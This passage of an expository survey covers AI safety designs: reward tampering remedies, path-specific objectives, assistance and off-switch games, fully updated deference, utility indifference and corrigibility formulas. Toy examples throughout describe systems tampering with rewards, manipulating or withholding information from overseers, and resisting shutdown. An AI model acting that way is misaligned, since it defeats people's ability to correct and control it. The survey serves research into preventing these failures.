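Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on a grid of twelve squares. A robot starts one square from the father and two from the mother, with a pile of money just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching the money if banking is the right career, or 1 for reaching the stethoscope if medicine is, and each turn subtracts 0.1 from its reward. Until it asks a parent, the robot treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. The default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so the counterfactual robot treats whichever career she would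 name as the right one. The standard robot accepts the answer of whichever parent it asks first.

| What the robot believes | Standard robot's own estimate | Standard robot's true reward | Counterfactual robot's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, whatever the other says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
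| They agree, and are equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard robot can predict the mother's answer, but its learning rule counts only answers it has heard, so it walks to her and back before taking the money. The counterfactual robot goes straight to the money.

In the second case, the standard robot avoids asking. As long as it hasn't heard "doctor", it values the money at half of 10, so it heads north and collects the money, which neither parent would have told it to do. In the third case, it asks the father because he is nearer. When he disagrees with the mother, it gets no reward, only the penalty for three turns.

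These figures favour the counterfactual robot, because "true reward" here means the reward according to the mother's answer, which that robot was built to use. If the father were right in the third case, the standard robot would score higher. The second case is better evidence because both parents agree, so nobody could defend the standard robot's choice.

A default policy also has to give people enough information. Suppose the default is to ask the woman what she wants and say nothing else. She would ask for quiet, because under that default she never hears about her neighbour's breathing machine. The assistant must then keep trying to silence the hum even if she actually learns about the machine and changes her mind. The natural-shifts rule has the same fault. The designer could add "and tell her any relevant facts" to the default, but would then have to specify which facts are relevant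 and how the assistant should present them.

### Tampering with the score

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, place this design among several remedies for a more general problem. *Reward tampering* means raising a score by interfering with the process that produces it. A system can do this in at least three ways:

- It can change the rule that turns situations into scores. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and a capable program could use it to set its own score.
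- It can change the feedback that people use to train or correct the rule, which is *feedback tampering*. An assistant that talks the woman round before she rates it is doing this.
- It can leave the rule alone and feed it false information. A self-driving car might exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and then stop driving.

The vacuum robot that dumps its dirt and cleans it up again exploits a badly chosen rule but leaves the scoring process intact, so it isn't tampering in this sense.

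Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with a robot that can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants only diamonds there. The robot mistakenly starts with a reward function that favours rocks, but passing the user corrects it. Two squares work as switches, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and stepping on a switch flips that item's score between −1 and +1. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both scores to +1 and then collects everything.

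### Judging plans by today's reward function

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber met this problem in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the program judge every plan by the reward function it has at the moment of planning. If S_t is the situation at step t and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that step, an ordinary system that plans at step k tries to maximise

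R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + …

while Schmidhuber's maximises

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + …

Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimisation*. Flipping the switches no longer helps the robot, because today's function will score whatever it collects afterwards.

This leaves open what the robot assumes about its own future. At the next step it will plan again, using whatever reward function it has by then. If the user has corrected it in the meantime, it may push rocks into the goal area and then have to clear them out. A robot that foresees this will try to prevent it by avoiding the user, so it keeps its mistaken function and gathers rocks. A robot that plans as if its current function will never change has no reason to avoid the user or seek her out, so it walks past her, gets the correction and gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues suggest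 that Q-learning may naturally produce robots of the second kind. They say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

An assistant for the woman with the hum could work the same way, judging its plans each day by what she wants that day. Talking her into not minding the hum would score −1, as under a fixed standard, but if she later changed her mind, the assistant would follow her new preference the next day. This avoids much of the lock-in that a fixed standard causes, but the design works only if the assistant doesn't plan around her change of mind. If it foresees that news of the breathing machine would make tomorrow's assistant leave the hum alone, it has a reason to keep the news from her today.

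Even an assistant that ignores this may have such a reason. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through what the system does. A number in a computer's memory might meet that condition, but the woman's preference doesn't, because she can act on it herself by ringing the builder to cancel. Once she hears about the machine, she will cancel, the hum will continue, and the assistant's plan will score 0 by today's standard instead of 4. The assistant therefore gains by keeping her from learning about the machine, although it has no interest in her preference as such. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions often won't hold fully, and recommend checking them case by case.

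Counterfactual learning has a different weakness, because it still gives the system a reason to find out what the overseer would have said. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system might forcefully interrogate its user to do so. They suggest combining the two approaches, so that the system plans for what it may learn, as a counterfactual learner does, but ignores the possibility of people changing the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the system would have no reason to stop her.

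None of this prevents a system from falsifying the information used to calculate its score. In another version of the example, the robot sees only four squares at a time and can stick pictures of diamonds over its own camera lens. An ordinary learner covers the lens with these pictures and goes to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues adopt a remedy that the AI researcher Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, which is to base the score on the system's own beliefs about the world. To predict what the camera will see when the pictures come off, the robot has to keep track of where the real diamonds are. By the same reasoning, an assistant scored on its own estimate of the noise in the room would gain nothing by telling the woman that the noise had stopped. The remedy works only if the reward function can read the system's beliefs correctly, and someone still has to write a good reward function.

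### Delicate state

The designs so far protect a reward function. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the idea to anything a designer would prefer a system not use as a means to its ends. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate action can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. A designer may have no defensible ranking of them, or may not trust the ranking they have. The law can also make something subtle in this sense, such as a market price that a trading program would profit from manipulating.

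Their approach divides the world into a delicate part, Z, and the rest, and gives the system credit only for effects that don't pass through Z. To score an action a, the designer also chooses a default action, ā. The score is

E[ U(a, π, Z_ā) ]

Here U is the ordinary total reward, π is the policy the system expects to follow after this action, and Z_ā is how the delicate part would have developed after the default action. The system therefore evaluates a mixed history in which it did a but people's preferences developed as if it had done ā. Its actions cannot alter Z_ā, so it has no control incentive over those preferences.

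Suppose a service is choosing between two feeds. A feed full of outrage earns 2 now and 10 later, because it shifts the reader's tastes. If her tastes stayed the same, it would earn only 1 later. A varied feed doesn't change her tastes, and earns 3 now and 4 later. The default, showing posts in date order, wouldn't change her tastes either.

| | Now | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage, ordinary scoring | 2 | 10 | 12 |
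| Varied, ordinary scoring | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Outrage, path-specific scoring | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Varied, path-specific scoring | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The system chooses outrage under ordinary scoring but the varied feed under path-specific scoring, because the latter values the later outrage posts as though the reader had never acquired a taste for them.

If her tastes change for some other reason, the service adapts to them rather than trying to keep them fixed. Farquhar and colleagues show this with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a man is standing on the path. An ordinary robot pushes him into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific robot scores its options as if he will stay where he is, so it goes the long way. If he falls in by himself, it takes the short way.

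They also tested a clumsy version that acts at random a tenth of the time and sometimes pushes the man in by accident. When that happens, it takes the short way too. It earns 1.43 on average, or 0.9 on a scale that subtracts 11 for pushing him, which is close to the 1 that a careful robot earns. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but it is less attractive for the feed. If the service accidentally shifts a reader's tastes towards outrage, its next decision starts from her new tastes, and outrage may then be the best thing to show her.

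### Choosing the default, and imagining two histories at once

The result depends heavily on the default. Suppose the designer chooses the service's existing feed as the default, and that feed is already full of outrage. The reader's tastes would shift anyway under that default, so the outrage feed keeps its score of 12. If a reader with those tastes finds the varied feed dull, and that feed earns only 2 later, its total falls to 5 and the outrage feed scores higher under path-specific scoring.

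Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to set the default. The most principled is to choose a trustworthy policy and simulate how people's preferences would develop under it. If that is too hard, the designer can use a rule for how preferences usually develop, or hold preferences at their present values. Earlier designs are special cases of this approach. Counterfactual reward learning simulates a default policy, and scoring by the current reward function treats the reward function as the delicate part and holds it fixed.

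To calculate the score, the designer needs a causal model of what affects what, and for anything beyond a single step, experiments alone can't supply the numbers. For example, an outrage feed may first change how long the reader spends on the service. That time affects later earnings directly, and it also affects her tastes. The formula uses the time she would spend after seeing outrage for the direct effect, and the time she would spend after seeing posts in date order for the effect on her tastes. No experiment can give one reader both amounts of time at once, but a designer can run a simulation twice and combine the results. In the real world, the designer has to add assumptions that the data can't confirm. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even a rough estimate removes the incentive to change people's preferences, provided it doesn't depend on what the system does. The system may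 still serve people badly if the estimate is poor.

The designer also has to observe what she wants to protect, which is difficult for beliefs and tastes. And she has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. It is a smaller decision than which preferences people ought to have.

### Tastes that drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tried their method on the toy news service of Krueger and colleagues, in which population-based training had made visitors' interests change faster. They treated visitors' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. They then used population-based training again, but compared the recommenders by path-specific scores. They calculated these scores in three versions, by holding interests at their starting values, by assuming that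 each visitor's favourite topic would grow slightly more popular at every step, and by simulating a service that chose articles at random.

Across 100 runs of each method, all three versions slowed the drift in visitors' interests. The version based on random articles did slightly better than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had tried, looked effective at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, which led to more drift.

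The method slowed the drift but didn't stop it. In this simulation, visitors grow more interested in whatever they see, so even a recommender that chose at random changed their interests somewhat. An accurate one changes them faster, because it keeps showing people the topics they already like. Removing the incentive doesn't prevent the drift that accurate recommendations cause.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition. Leaving the delicate part alone is safe only if that part is *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. People's political beliefs might be stable, since most people hear arguments from many directions and can think for themselves. But if the posts that interest a reader most also radicalise him,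 a service designed only to interest him today will radicalise him even though it has no incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues say that earlier designs in this family relied on stability without acknowledging it. A single bad case can show that something is unstable, but proving stability seems hard.

### A teacher who doesn't care what the pupil believes

Steven Byrnes raises a more basic objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He considers the proposal that an AI should give people relevant information without aiming at what they end up wanting, and grants that it fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation well. This proposal is also more lenient than Max Harms's formal measure, which would lower an assistant's score for telling the woman about the breathing machine. Her change of mind would not affect a path-specific score.

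Byrnes rejects the proposal anyway, because he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be to discover true and important things, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. Someone explaining a new and unintuitive idea has to notice where the listener is confused and keep trying until the idea is clear, which means aiming for a particular result in the listener's mind. Since beliefs and desires are entangled, it also means trying, to some extent, to shape what the listener will want. Byrnes would like an AI to resemble "a disagreeable nerd that wants us to have a good understanding", and he doubts that the kind of AI he studies could explain anything difficult without caring whether people understood it.

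The formula supports his claim if the designer treats a pupil's beliefs as delicate. It then scores each explanation as if the pupil believed what he would have believed without it. A brilliant explanation therefore scores no higher than gibberish, which is easier to write.

A designer can reply by protecting only the student's desires and rewarding changes in his beliefs. For the law student who wandered into a geology class, the tutor's score could depend on whether he can read a rock face, while his choice of career is treated as delicate. The tutor would then have a reason to teach him geology but would gain nothing if he gave up law. He might still give up law as a side effect of learning geology.

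This answers much of the objection, but it can also discourage good teaching. Pupils learn more when a subject interests them, so much of what a good teacher does works by changing what pupils want. If the student's interest in geology is delicate, the formula scores a fascinating lesson as though it had not made him any more interested, and the tutor has less reason to make lessons fascinating. If his interest isn't delicate, the tutor has a reason to increase it, perhaps until he drops law. The designer has to decide how much enthusiasm a tutor may aim for, which is the kind of question the method was meant to avoid.

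The reply also requires a way to measure understanding. In geology, an examiner who already knows the answers can mark the student's work. But Byrnes is mostly concerned with discoveries that only the AI has made, so no examiner would know the answers. If the score depends on whether people feel they have understood, the system may learn to produce that feeling, much as the models in the reading experiment learned to persuade their evaluators.

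One commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a narrower permission. An AI could aim to influence people's beliefs only on questions they have asked it, and without considering what they will do with the answers. For example, an AI helping a company draft the document that sets out how its models should behave may help the staff understand the considerations, but may not steer them towards the document it would prefer. If it has concerns about the usual approach, it should leave a note that states them openly and gives reasons a person can follow. The commenter accepts that the explanations might be worse, but expects that much of the useful help would remain. This would still allow the teaching that Byrnes wants, as long as somebody asks for it. The main weakness is that it relies on the system considering nothing beyond its present answer, which the hidden incentives found by Krueger and colleagues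 make hard to guarantee.

Another commenter describes, with low confidence, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. The AI would consider the people its user might become after each action it could take, and act only if those future selves, taken together, would like the action. Most of those selves would reject an advertisement so persuasive that it made people content with a ruined world, because the selves who never saw the advertisement could ask what it had done.

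For a teacher, though, the answer depends on how the designer weights the imagined selves. Suppose one experience would raise the moral weight someone gives to cats over dogs by 1, and nothing would lower it. If the selves who have the experience and the selves who never do count equally, the proposal allows a shift of about 0.5. The shift will be smaller if the designer gives less weight to complicated actions and the experience is complicated to arrange. The commenter mentions this difficulty and adds that the scheme would probably fail for very capable systems if only future humans did the judging.

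### Keeping people out of the model

Manipulation also requires the ability to influence people, and a system that knows little about human psychology can't easily predict which remark will change somebody's mind, even if it would gain a lot by doing so. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, then researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urge more work on systems that don't model people at all. They use "human model" to mean any learned stand-in for what people want or approve of, which would include the reward models used to train today's chatbots.

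Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that a favourable review of a system's work is stronger evidence that the work is good if the system has no model of humans. Suppose an AI designs a transit network for a new city, and reviewers think the plans look excellent. If the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, the plans probably look good because they are good. If it also knows what reviewers like, it may have found plans that merely look good. They compare this to an exam, where a student's mark reflects what she knows if she has studied the subject, but partly reflects skill at passing exams if she has practised on past papers. Withholding the human model doesn't remove the problem completely, because engineers who keep rejecting and repairing a system until its plans please them are also selecting for plans that fool them, but Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is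 weaker.

They also worry about mistakes in building the system. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation" in the space of possible designs. Both use the same knowledge of how somebody will react, so a small error could turn modelling into manipulation. Other errors may also do more damage in a system that models people. If a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong in a system that solves puzzles, it will avoid solving puzzles, but the same mistake in a system that has learned what people value could make it pursue the opposite.

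A system that doesn't model people is much less useful. Designers turned to learning from people because they couldn't write down what they wanted, and without a model of people, somebody has to write it down. That may be possible for proving theorems, but it is unclear how the theorems would then improve anyone's life. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this, and add that modelling people may be the best way to perform well at many tasks. The tasks themselves also contain some information about people. The task of designing a transit network describes its passengers, and even abstract puzzles carry traces of the people who set them.

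Keeping a system ignorant of people also conflicts with other safeguards, because overseers who inspect its reasoning and correct it will teach it something about themselves. Byrnes's objection applies even more strongly to this proposal than to the path-specific one, since a tutor that can't model its pupil can't tell where he is confused. Byrnes has himself considered building an AI that resembles a brilliant engineer with no social skills. He has some ideas about how to do it but expects that a sufficiently capable system would eventually learn to understand people.

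Designers of language models have largely lost the option of building systems that don't model people. These systems learn from text that people wrote, and the best of them already out-persuade champion debaters. Kumar and Garrabrant expected a system trained in computer-generated worlds to be much less likely to learn about people, so the option remains open for specialised systems whose tasks can be defined precisely. They advise designers to decide early, because a system should either model people very well or not model them at all.

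## Designs that make the system uncertain and correctable

Designers can let a system model people and still make it uncertain about its model. If the system is unsure what a person wants, it has a reason to ask her before it acts and to stop when she objects. Russell's assistance games rely on this uncertainty. Other designs don't rely on it and aim for a system that accepts correction whatever its goal.

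### The assistance game

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share the same payoff, which is the person's utility. Only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to infer it from her actions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) with arriving at the idea independently. Fern's group proved that finding the machine's best action belongs to a class of problems with no known fast solution, so a real system could only approximate it.

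Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a babysitting robot that takes the children to the park every Saturday. One Saturday the park is on fire, and their mother barricades the door and screams at the robot to stop. A robot with a fixed instruction pushes past her, but a robot in an assistance game treats her behaviour as evidence that she doesn't want the children to go, and stays at home.

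Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) when such a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine has an action in mind and three options. It can act at once and bypass her, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it. In the notation of *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the action's value U is a random variable to the machine, while the person knows the actual number. The three options have these expected values:

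- Act: E[U]
- Switch off: 0
- Defer: E[max(U, 0)]

The last formula assumes that the person allows the action when it is good for her and stops it when it isn't. The larger of U and 0 is never less than either, so on average deferring is at least as good as acting or switching off.

Suppose the assistant dealing with the hum is considering having a builder open the wall. It thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that the woman would value this at +10, and 0.4 that she would value it at −10 because of the dust and damage. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the assistant defers to her, she allows the good outcome and prevents the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than acting. The assistant needs no separate rule of obedience, because it learns from her answer whether she wants the work done.

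### When the doubt runs out

The gain from deferring shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident that she wants the work done.

| Probability that the work is good | Act | Defer | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

An assistant that is certain gains nothing by asking, and if asking causes even a slight delay, it does better by going ahead.

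People also make mistakes. If the woman gives the wrong answer with probability e, and the work is good with probability p, deferring is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). Deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p, so she has to be wrong less often than the assistant would be if it went ahead without asking. An assistant that is 95 per cent sure will override a woman who is wrong one time in ten. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. The machine never disables its off switch if the person is perfectly rational, but if the person's rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain, and even then uncertainty may not be enough.

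*The Oversight Game* reports that Garber and colleagues showed in 2025 that private information can lead even a machine that shares the person's goals to resist shutdown. For example, an assistant that has seen excellent references for the builder but can't show them to the woman may expect her to stop work that she would have liked.

### If the system can influence the answer

So far the woman's answer has depended only on what she wants. Suppose the assistant could word its question so that she always says yes. If her preferences stay the same, her answer no longer provides any information about them, and the score for deferring falls from 6 points to 2. The assistant therefore has a reason to ask neutrally, and even to tell her about the dust. This is the most attractive feature of the design, because the system improves its own score by protecting her judgement.

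The assistant has no reason to avoid manipulating its overseer once it trusts its own judgement more than hers. When it is 95 per cent sure and she is wrong one time in ten, an honest question is worth 8.5 and a guaranteed yes is worth 9. It gains by manipulating her in the same cases where it would gain by ignoring her. An observer who saw it ask permission every time might wrongly conclude that it was deferring to her.

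If the assistant can change her preferences, its uncertainty about them may not protect her. Suppose the payoff depends on what she wants after the conversation, and the assistant can make her want the wall opened, at a penalty of 1 point. Opening it is then certain to please her and scores 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 6 for an honest question. The off-switch result depends on her preferences being fixed before the machine acts, and the same condition mattered in the dispute over Bayesian learners.

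### The problem of fully updated deference

Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think the design can fail even while the machine is still unsure. Astral Codex Ten explains their argument with a machine whose learning has gone so badly wrong that it is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips, and is unsure only about the colour. People trying to shut it down argue that if it lets them, they will build a world with plenty of their favourite colour. The machine asks which colour they like, and when they say red, it kills them and makes red paperclips.

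The machine has used an option missing from the off-switch game, which is to stay on, find out what it still needs to know, and then act. Suppose the assistant's learning rule is flawed and will eventually settle on a utility function that isn't quite the woman's. She answers according to her real preferences, but the flaw that makes her correction necessary also makes the assistant judge her wrong one time in five. Deferring is then worth 10 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 4. If the assistant can study her without permission until its doubts are settled, at a penalty of 1, it opens the wall only when that is right by its own standard. This is worth 6 − 1 = 5, so it refuses to stop.

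MIRI calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once a machine has learned everything it expects to learn, it has no further reason to defer, and if it foresees this, it has a reason to protect itself beforehand.

Astral Codex Ten printed several replies from Russell. He said the paperclip example requires a designer to give zero probability to every goal except three colours of paperclip, which no sensible designer would do. He added that if learning ended with a function under which people still got 99.9 per cent of the utility they could have had, they would probably be far better off than through their own efforts. He also pointed out that staying on to observe is itself an action. Nobody need mind if it is guaranteed to be harmless, but a machine that is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line can't be sure that people would allow it to stay on, so it should ask.

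Yudkowsky answered that the machine stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people can now state would by then have settled far from human values. A perfect rule would produce what he calls a *sovereign*, a machine good enough to be left in charge. But even a sovereign wouldn't let people shut it down, and its makers couldn't add a line of code they had left out.

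Astral Codex Ten does not take a side, and says the dispute seems to depend on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people that nothing can correct. Yudkowsky seems right about the logic, since doubt about which hypothesis is true does not help if all the hypotheses are wrong. Russell's figure of 99.9 per cent is reassuring only if small errors in the learning rule lead to small losses, and they may not. His point about observation holds as long as it is difficult to observe people without their permission. In the example, the assistant would defer if secret study carried a penalty of more than 2 points. The design should therefore be safer for weak systems than for very capable ones.

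They also disagreed about whether anyone could build such a machine. MIRI says nobody knows how to give a goal like "maximise what this person wants" to a system trained by the usual methods of deep learning, which adjust a neural network bit by bit towards higher scores. Russell replied that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people program directly. Someone still has to choose the rule for inferring preferences. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a writer who spends the day rewriting an article while frowning and cursing, and the rule would have to determine whether this reveals a preference for doing so. Russell thinks finding such a rule would still be progress. He compares it to writing an algorithm for square roots, which is easier than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number.

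### Balancing the payoffs of correction

If doubt can run out, a designer may prefer a system that accepts correction even when it is sure it is right. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues set out what this would require in a 2015 paper called *Corrigibility*. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases their five criteria for a system with a shutdown button:

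- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It doesn't prevent people from pressing the button.
- It doesn't press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
- Any systems it creates also respect shutdown commands.
- Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal.

The second and third criteria are hard to satisfy together because shutdown can be worth too little or too much to the assistant. Suppose the assistant expects 8 points if it keeps working. If shutdown is worth 0, it gains 8 points by discouraging the woman from pressing the button. If shutdown is worth 20, it gains 12 points by frightening her into pressing it. *Utility indifference*, which Soares and colleagues developed from earlier work by Armstrong, gives the system the same expected score whether or not it is shut down. Shutdown here would be worth 8 points, so the assistant would gain nothing by influencing her decision.

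The balance is hard to keep. Suppose the assistant's work is equally likely to turn out to be worth 12 points or 4, and its score for shutdown equals the score it expects if nobody presses the button. If she presses at random, it averages 8. But if the assistant gets her to press the button whenever the work is going badly, it scores 12 when the button stays unpressed, and shutdown is also worth 12. Its average rises to 12 without any improvement in its work. Goldstein, a philosopher who has proposed an alternative, notes that Soares and colleagues worried about such incentives to "manage the news". *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes another version, in which the system deceives itself into expecting a high score just before it shuts down. An indifferent system also has no reason to give up even one point to keep the button working.

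Utility indifference covers only the woman's decision about the button. If the assistant's ordinary goal is her satisfaction, persuading her not to mind the hum still scores 9 and silencing it still scores 4. The balancing term rises with the score the assistant expects, so it doesn't discourage the persuasion.

It is also unclear whether a system should always avoid causing its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops that requirement because a system whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. For example, an assistant that discovers a gas pipe behind the wall should tell the woman, even though she will then call a halt. So even a rule that covers only the shutdown button needs some way to distinguish warning people from scaring them into pressing it.

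### Counting the goals it might have later

Under Goldstein's alternative, *utility aggregation*, a machine decides using Pettigrew's weighted average of present and future values. Such a machine might accept a new goal because that goal also counts in its decision.

Goldstein's example is a machine that has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1 point. If it keeps its goal, it will make 500 more. If it lets people change the goal, it will make 500 staples instead, and the new goal will value each at 10 points.

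| | Judged by its present goal | Judged by its later goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accept the staple goal | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

An ordinary machine uses only the first column and resists the change. The aggregating machine accepts the change if it expects people to supply the new goal they promised, because the same work earns more points under that goal. Goldstein calls this *sweetening*. He suggests starting machines with fairly dull goals, so that people always have something better to offer.

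The obvious drawback is that the machine could, without waiting for an offer, rewrite its own goal to give itself 10 points per paperclip, or manipulate people into rewriting it. A riggable learner has the same drawback.

One of Goldstein's two proposed repairs gives less weight to goals that assign more points. In the example, the machine is indifferent between keeping and changing its goal if its present goal has about 89 per cent of the weight. If the new goal valued each staple at 100 points, the figure would be about 99 per cent. Below these weights the machine seeks the change, and above them it resists, so this repair depends on the same delicate balance as utility indifference. Goldstein argues that his version is nevertheless more general, because it applies to any change of goal and not only to shutdown. This is useful for a system that runs a hospital or an electricity grid, which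 people would not want to shut down every time it needs correcting.

The other repair counts future goals only when the machine considers actions that take little effort. People can make a change easy when they want it and hard when they don't, so the machine would accept a change they offered but wouldn't work hard to bring one about. Goldstein concedes that it might still nudge people in ways that take hardly any effort, and suggests using both repairs together. The effort rule depends on manipulation taking a lot of effort, but the assistant with the hum found persuasion much easier than fixing the hum.

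### Instructions from a person who hasn't been misled

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, put the overseer's judgement into the definition of control. A system leaves a person in control if it fully follows her instructions and doesn't inappropriately influence her decision to stop using it. They call their formal version *shutdown instructability*. In Nayebi's restatement, it has three conditions:

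- *Obedience*: the system shuts down whenever the person tells it to.
- *Vigilance*: the person tells it to shut down whenever, given what she knows, she can expect to be worse off if it continues.
- *Caution*: an immediate shutdown would not be expected to harm her.

Carey and Everitt prove that a system that meets their conditions benefits the person, or at least doesn't harm her on average, and leaves her in control. The off-switch example shows why vigilance matters. Suppose the probabilities are reversed, so that opening the wall is good with probability 0.4 and bad with probability 0.6. If the woman is vigilant, she stops the assistant when opening the wall would be bad, and gains 4 points on average. If the assistant has talked her into always saying yes, she loses 2 points on average, even though it obeys every instruction she gives. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in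 artificial agents* (2024) compares shutdown instructability, which rules out delaying shutdown by influencing the person, with its own weaker definition, which allows this as long as the system shuts down later.

The definition deals with manipulation more directly than a balanced payoff does, but much depends on how one reads vigilance. In Nayebi's wording, the woman need only respond sensibly to what she knows, so an assistant could keep her ignorant of the gas pipe by saying nothing and still meet the condition. On Hudson's stricter reading of Carey and Everitt, the system must keep her informed enough to stop it whenever that would be best for her. Carey and Everitt say that vigilance and caution are value-laden concepts. Their theorem assumes that nobody has influenced her inappropriately, so a designer still has to work out which influences are inappropriate. The theorem also measures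 benefit by her values, so it doesn't settle which values to use if the system has changed them.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms thinks it is a mistake to add corrigibility to a system that has other goals. A system with the goal of curing cancer has reasons to avoid shutdown, because it can't cure cancer once it is off, and these reasons conflict with any rules its designers add. He proposes training a system whose only goal is to be corrigible. It would cure cancer if its overseer asked, but only because she had asked.

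Harms tried to express this goal as a formula, starting with the overseer's power. He imagines a queen who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite nine times out of ten and orders one of the others by mistake the rest of the time. If her servants bring what she orders 70 per cent of the time, her meals are worth 44.5 on average. Meals ordered by somebody with random tastes would be worth 13.3 to her, so her power is the difference, about 31. If her servants always bring what she orders, her power rises to about 57. If they read her face and bring her favourite whatever she says, she eats pizza every night but her power is zero, because her orders make no difference. A system that forced her to order pizza would also leave her with no power, because her orders would no longer depend on what she wanted.

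A system that maximised her power might still rewrite her values if that made her more powerful. Harms therefore multiplied two terms:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(V under π, V under π₀)

Empowerment is how much more power she has under the system's policy π than under π₀, the policy of doing nothing. The second term compares the values V she is likely to have under each policy. It equals 1 if the values match exactly and approaches 0 as they diverge.

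This penalises every departure from the values she would have had under inaction, whatever caused it. Harms suggests exp(−D) as one measure of similarity, where D is the measure of drift that developers use when they train chatbots from human feedback. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the woman will go on wanting quiet if the assistant says nothing, and a 10 per cent chance if it tells her about her neighbour's breathing machine. If this counts as a change in her values, telling her multiplies the score by about 0.17, so the assistant would tell her only if the news made her nearly six times as empowered. The penalty would be no larger for a lie that had the same effect on her.

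Harms raised this objection himself when he published the formula, noting that it would discourage a system from discussing even the history of philosophy. He added that the system might brainwash people to undo changes it had caused. One reader pointed out that the system also couldn't defend its overseers against manipulation by others. If a propagandist would have changed their values had the system done nothing, protecting them would move their values away from that baseline. Harms agreed and said the problem was worse, because the system couldn't even give them tools to protect themselves.

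The reader was disappointed because corrigibility had seemed to offer safety without an account of human values, but defining manipulation now required one. Harms replied that the system would need a rough understanding of people's values to avoid disrupting them, but that designers would not need a complete account in advance. He also suggested a shorter baseline, in which the system would compare what people value now with what they would value if it froze for a minute, instead of imagining a whole future without it. The system could then protect people from a propagandist if they asked. But the breathing machine remains a problem, since the woman may change her mind within a minute of hearing about it.

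Another reader suggested that each instruction could permit a certain amount of influence. Someone who asks to learn philosophy would accept the influence a philosophy lesson ordinarily has. Harms liked the idea but worried that a system might use the allowance in some other way, for example by letting a propagandist convert its student in return for resources. He would rather train systems on conservative, uncontroversial examples than on any formula, and have them learn to stay passive in situations the examples didn't cover. The first reader thought that such a collection could mix several ideas of manipulation, and that the one the system learned would then depend on luck.

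Harms later found a much worse flaw and withdrew the formula. It calculates power from two imagined cases, scoring both by the same values. It takes the score when the person's order expresses those values, although her own are different, and subtracts the score when her order matches her own values. The system can therefore score highly by obeying orders that don't match the person's values and making the world terrible when they do match, as real people's orders usually do. Removing the subtraction avoids this, but could encourage the system to accumulate power whenever an order is ambiguous.

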